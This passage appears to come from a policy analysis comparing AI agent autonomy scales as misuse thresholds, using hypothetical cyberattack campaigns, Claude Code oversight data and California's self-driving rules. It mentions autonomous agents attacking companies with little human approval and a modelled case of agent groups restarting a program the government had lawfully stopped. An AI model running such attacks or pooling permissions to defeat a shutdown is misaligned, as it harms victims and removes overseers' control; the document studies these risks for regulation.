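1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. (The operator of a campaign may do far less than this.)
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks the user for advice and preferences.
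4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants permission for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

A is at level 1. B is at level 4 if the operator mostly approves proposals and gets agents moving again when they stall, or level 3 if the agents need advice on strategy. C looks like level 5, but a level 5 agent has no way to accept input. The agents in C may have been able to ask for help and not needed it, which would strictly put them at level 4.

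Feng and colleagues recognise that levels 4 and 5 can be equally dangerous. They argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn money by itself, even though a safety framework might rate the second as less safe. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

They also propose "autonomy certificates", which a government institute, non-profit or company could issue. The developer would submit its agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The certifier would run private tests and then certify a maximum level for that agent with its model, tools and environment. Changing any of these would require renewing the certificate.

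A certificate could help a company decide whether to let someone else's agent into its systems. It would do little about B, because a thief can connect the same model to different tools, and the resulting agent can attack without a certificate.

### Six cybersecurity levels adapted from driving

The engineering society SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its J3016 standard. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts these levels to security work. At Level 0 a person works without any tools, and at Level 1 with conventional hacking tools. At Level 2 a language model helps to plan the work, but the person carries it out. A Level 3 system runs complete attack sequences in well-defined situations and leaves unusual cases to a person. A Level 4 system does the whole job with very little human intervention, and a Level 5 system does every task in all conditions with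 none.

A is at Level 2. B seems to fit the description of Level 4, but Mayoral-Vilches also argues that a system that requires a human click can be at most Level 3. The levels also depend on the range of tasks a system can do, and a Level 4 system must be able to mitigate the flaws it finds, which a thief has no reason to do. If only the tasks count, B and C are both at Level 3.

The scale is meant to stop security companies from overselling their products, which helps explain these results. For example, the makers of XBOW, an AI penetration tester, called it fully autonomous, although their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Customers might supervise a tool less because of its label, so a label that is too low is safer for them than one that is too high. A regulator worried about attackers has the opposite concern, so a scale that favors low labels would err in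 the wrong direction if a drafter used it for a risk threshold.

### Approving each action or supervising within limits

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) grades the autonomy of single actions in software security from L0 to L4. At L0 a person acts, and at L1 the machine advises. At L2 the machine acts after a person approves that particular action. At L3 the machine acts within limits a person set in advance, and the person can stop it. At L4 the machine acts and people find out afterwards or not at all. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether people mean L2 or L3.

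B combines the two, because the operator individually approves five of the 1,000 actions per target and lets the agents take the rest within whatever limits those approvals set.

Ghanem bases the highest permissible level on five properties of the action: how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly someone must decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the inputs. A testing agent may therefore run at L4 when it looks for flaws in isolated software and at L3 when it attacks an isolated copy of a system. It may run no higher than L2 against live systems, and only with explicit authorisation for each target.

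The authorisation is the most useful part for a misuse threshold, because the level alone can't distinguish an honest penetration tester from the operator in B.

| What the scale grades | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's role (1–5) | 1 | 4, or 3 if the agents need advice | 5, or 4 if they could have asked for help |
| Security tasks and human involvement (0–5) | 2 | 3, though the description of 4 also fits | 3 by tasks, at least 4 by human involvement |
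| Control over each action (L0–L4) | L1 | L2 at checkpoints, roughly L3 between them | L4, or L3 if someone is watching and can stop it |

### Safeguards for each level

The user-role scale is the easiest to turn into a set of duties, because B and C usually get different levels and both are well above A. A drafter could attach safeguards like these to it, with each level keeping those of the levels below:

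| Least involved role in which the user can make the model succeed | Added safeguards |
|---|---|
| Operator or collaborator | Usage rules and refusals of plainly malicious requests |
| Consultant | Tests with a human partner; monitoring that links one customer's sessions |
| Approver | Identity checks, limits on campaign-style use, stronger protection against theft |
| Observer | A halt in development until there are controls on unauthorised actions by the model |

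A model good enough for B would then require serious safeguards, and only one good enough for C would trigger a halt. Feng and colleagues suggest that the tests should also differ by level. Testers would focus mainly on long-term planning for agents at levels 4 and 5, and on how the agent decides when to consult its user for those at levels 2 and 3.

### Levels that change with the user

The scales describe a deployment, meaning a model with particular tools, settings and users. A developer has to classify the model itself, so using graded levels in a threshold assumes that a model has a level apart from any deployment.

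Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found large differences between users of Claude Code. New users let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

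In Ghanem's terms, these users moved from L2 towards L3. They fit the user-role scale less well, because someone who approves nothing looks like an observer, but these users can interrupt to give new directions and an observer can't.

Experience may not explain the whole difference. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before every action, so some people may just have been slow to change it, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. But better models don't seem to explain the whole difference either. The longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system".

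People also seem to supervise less when the work is harder. Among the actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on the most complex tasks, such as finding zero-day exploits. Anthropic thinks both figures are probably overestimates.

A developer can also change the autonomy level for many users at once. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most prompts with an automated check in new sessions on several plans. On a scale based on human approvals, this moved many deployments up a level without any change to the model.

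In the same data, users rejected only 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presented. At those rates, the operator in B would refuse four or five of 150 single actions but nearly 60 of 150 plans. B's checkpoints are more like plans, since each covers a whole stage and takes six minutes to review. Software developers' choices are an imperfect guide to what thieves would do, but the difference between the two rates is a reason to record what each approval was for.

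### Classifying a model by its highest reliable level

A developer could classify a model by the highest autonomy level at which it works reliably, and assume that somebody will run it at that level. It then wouldn't have to predict what users will do.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework mainly from ExxonMobil, grades what an agent can do separately from what a company allows it to do. The company can set the permission level below the capability level but not above it. An agent that can finish a job from a goal alone might still need a supervisor's approval for its actions. Permission restricts a company's own agents, but thieves can give their agents any permission they like. A misuse threshold should therefore use the capability level.

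Feng and colleagues describe "assisted evaluation", a way to find this level. Testers first run the agent without help. If it doesn't reach a set success rate, they try again with a person who only approves or rejects, then with one who gives advice, and so on. The agent's level is the least human involvement with which it reaches that rate.

The method grades the kind of help an agent needs, not the amount. An agent that needs one piece of advice would be at level 3 and one that needs 500 approvals would be at level 4, even if the advice took a minute and the approvals took a week. To account for the amount of help, testers would also have to measure the operator's time.

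A model's level also depends on the success rate required. The model in the earlier 20-step example finishes 36% of the time alone and 92% of the time with up to two repairs. If "reliably" means at least half the time, the model is at level 4, provided that a repair counts as getting a stuck agent moving. If one success in ten is enough, as in the two-limb draft, it is at level 5.

Testers could separate levels 4 and 5 by repeating the approvals-only runs described earlier with a script that answers "yes" in place of the person. An attacker could write such a script in a few minutes, so a model that succeeds with it belongs at level 5. This would prevent a developer from lowering a model's classification by adding a permission prompt. The script can't repair mistakes, so a model that needs repairs would stay at level 4 or below.

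With these additions, a developer can classify a model even though its users will run it at many different levels of autonomy. That classification still doesn't determine how to classify an incident, which depends on what the operator did.

### Why one scale can rank two systems wrongly

An agent's autonomy depends on how long it runs, how many kinds of action it can take, how much authority people have delegated to it, and whether it can create further agents. A single scale has to ignore some of these factors or combine them.

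*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* separates an agent's autonomy, or how rarely it stops for approval, from its "action space", or what it can reach. Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction, giving the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. This agent has high autonomy but can do little harm. On the user-role scale, it could rank above the agents in B, which break into companies but stop five times to ask for approval.

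A graded scale can also rank a dangerous agent too low. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, run commands and manage files. It placed them at only the third of six levels on Mirsky's autonomy scale because they couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them. The next level requires an agent to notice this and hand control to a person. The scale therefore ranks a careful agent above a reckless one with the same powers, which is reasonable for measuring competence but not danger.

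Agents that create or work with other agents cause a further problem, because a scale normally grades one agent at a time. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyses a small model of a computing centre with five agents, each with its own limited permissions. Starting from normal conditions, no single agent could restart a program that the government had lawfully stopped, but ten of the 31 possible groups could, including one of only two agents. This is a calculation about permissions in an invented system, not an experiment with real AI. In the model, a group could do exactly what one agent holding all its permissions could do, which suggests that testers could grade the whole group as a single agent.

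To answer the broader objection, it is easier to fix most of the dimensions in the threshold's wording than to grade each one separately. Four dimensions with three grades each would make 81 profiles, and someone would have to decide which duties go with each. The two-limb draft fixes most of them by specifying a complete attack on an organisation with ordinary defences, and how many hours it would take a skilled person. Only the amount of human help still varies, and one scale can measure that.

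### What happened with driving automation

Regulators have used autonomy levels for cars for years. At SAE Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, such as on a highway, but the driver must be ready to take over.

California required makers to get a permit before putting Level 3 cars on public roads, but not Level 2 cars. According to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, a definition that took effect in April 2018 applied the state's rules on deploying autonomous vehicles to Levels 3, 4 and 5. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles excluded driver assistance that can't operate a car "without the active physical control or monitoring of a human".

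Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software steers through traffic but needs a driver to supervise it. The DMV treated it as Level 2 and so didn't regulate it as an autonomous vehicle, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine. The department told the magazine that Tesla would need authorisation if the software's capabilities changed enough to meet the definition of an autonomous vehicle.

Several experts thought Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta already met the threshold for autonomy. Smith (2021) argued that California's rules must cover unfinished self-driving systems tested with a human safety driver, because otherwise the state's category of autonomous vehicles "testing with a driver" would be empty. Smith had made the same complaint about Uber five years earlier. Koopman (2021) pointed out that under J3016 a feature's level depends on what its designers intend it to do. Widen and Koopman (2021),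 in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, urged states to classify the beta as Level 3 or 4.

The California DMV did act against Tesla over its product names, deciding in December 2025 that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). This was consistent with treating the software as Level 2, since a driver-assistance system doesn't need a permit but shouldn't be sold as self-driving.

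California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The main duties still seem to begin at Level 3. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* specifies what manufacturers must submit for Level 3 and for Levels 4 and 5. Before deployment, most manufacturers must also drive at least 50,000 test miles on public roads and describe their safety case.

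Two other changes are more useful to someone drafting an AI threshold. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department may decide whether a vehicle is autonomous using the maker's demonstrations, reports from other regulators and even media coverage, so it doesn't have to rely on the maker's label. The DMV also stopped requiring companies to report every time autonomous mode was switched off, because the counts included routine and precautionary cases and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report when a test driver takes over because the system failed. A similar rule for a campaign would count only the repairs instead of all 150 approvals.

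The comparison has limits. Tesla may have called its system Level 2 simply because it needed a driver. A driver who brakes in time also protects other people, whereas the operator in B protects only the campaign. And carmakers decide how their cars hand over control, while someone who steals a model can change how its agents do so. But California shows that a six-level scale can work like a single threshold if nearly all the duties begin at one level.

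### How many levels, and where the duties should start

Suppose the full set of safeguards costs a developer $20 million a year. With a single threshold, a developer whose model is close to the line saves $20 million if it can successfully argue that the model falls just below it. If four steps of equal cost replace the threshold, the same argument saves only $5 million, although there are now four lines to argue about. If $17 million of the cost comes at the last step, the incentive to argue that a model falls below that step is almost as strong as before.

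Adding levels therefore closes the gap only if substantial duties begin at a level that B reaches. A five-level scale with all its serious duties at "observer" would miss B just as a full-autonomy threshold does. A framework with only two thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, can cover B. The main benefit of grading is matching duties to dangers. It also gives some warning, since a developer that sees a model move from level 3 to level 4 has time to prepare for level 5.

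Autonomy levels don't measure scale. Someone who approves attacks on 4,000 companies a year is classed as an approver, the same as someone who approves attacks on one.

Three levels based on operator time would probably work better than five based on roles. For an attack that takes a skilled person 40 hours, the levels could be no human time, up to one hour, and more than one hour, which would put C, B and A at separate levels. A model that needs 65 minutes of help would still just miss the middle level and fall into the lowest. That matters less if developers have some duties at the lowest level too, such as repeating the test whenever they improve the model or its tools.
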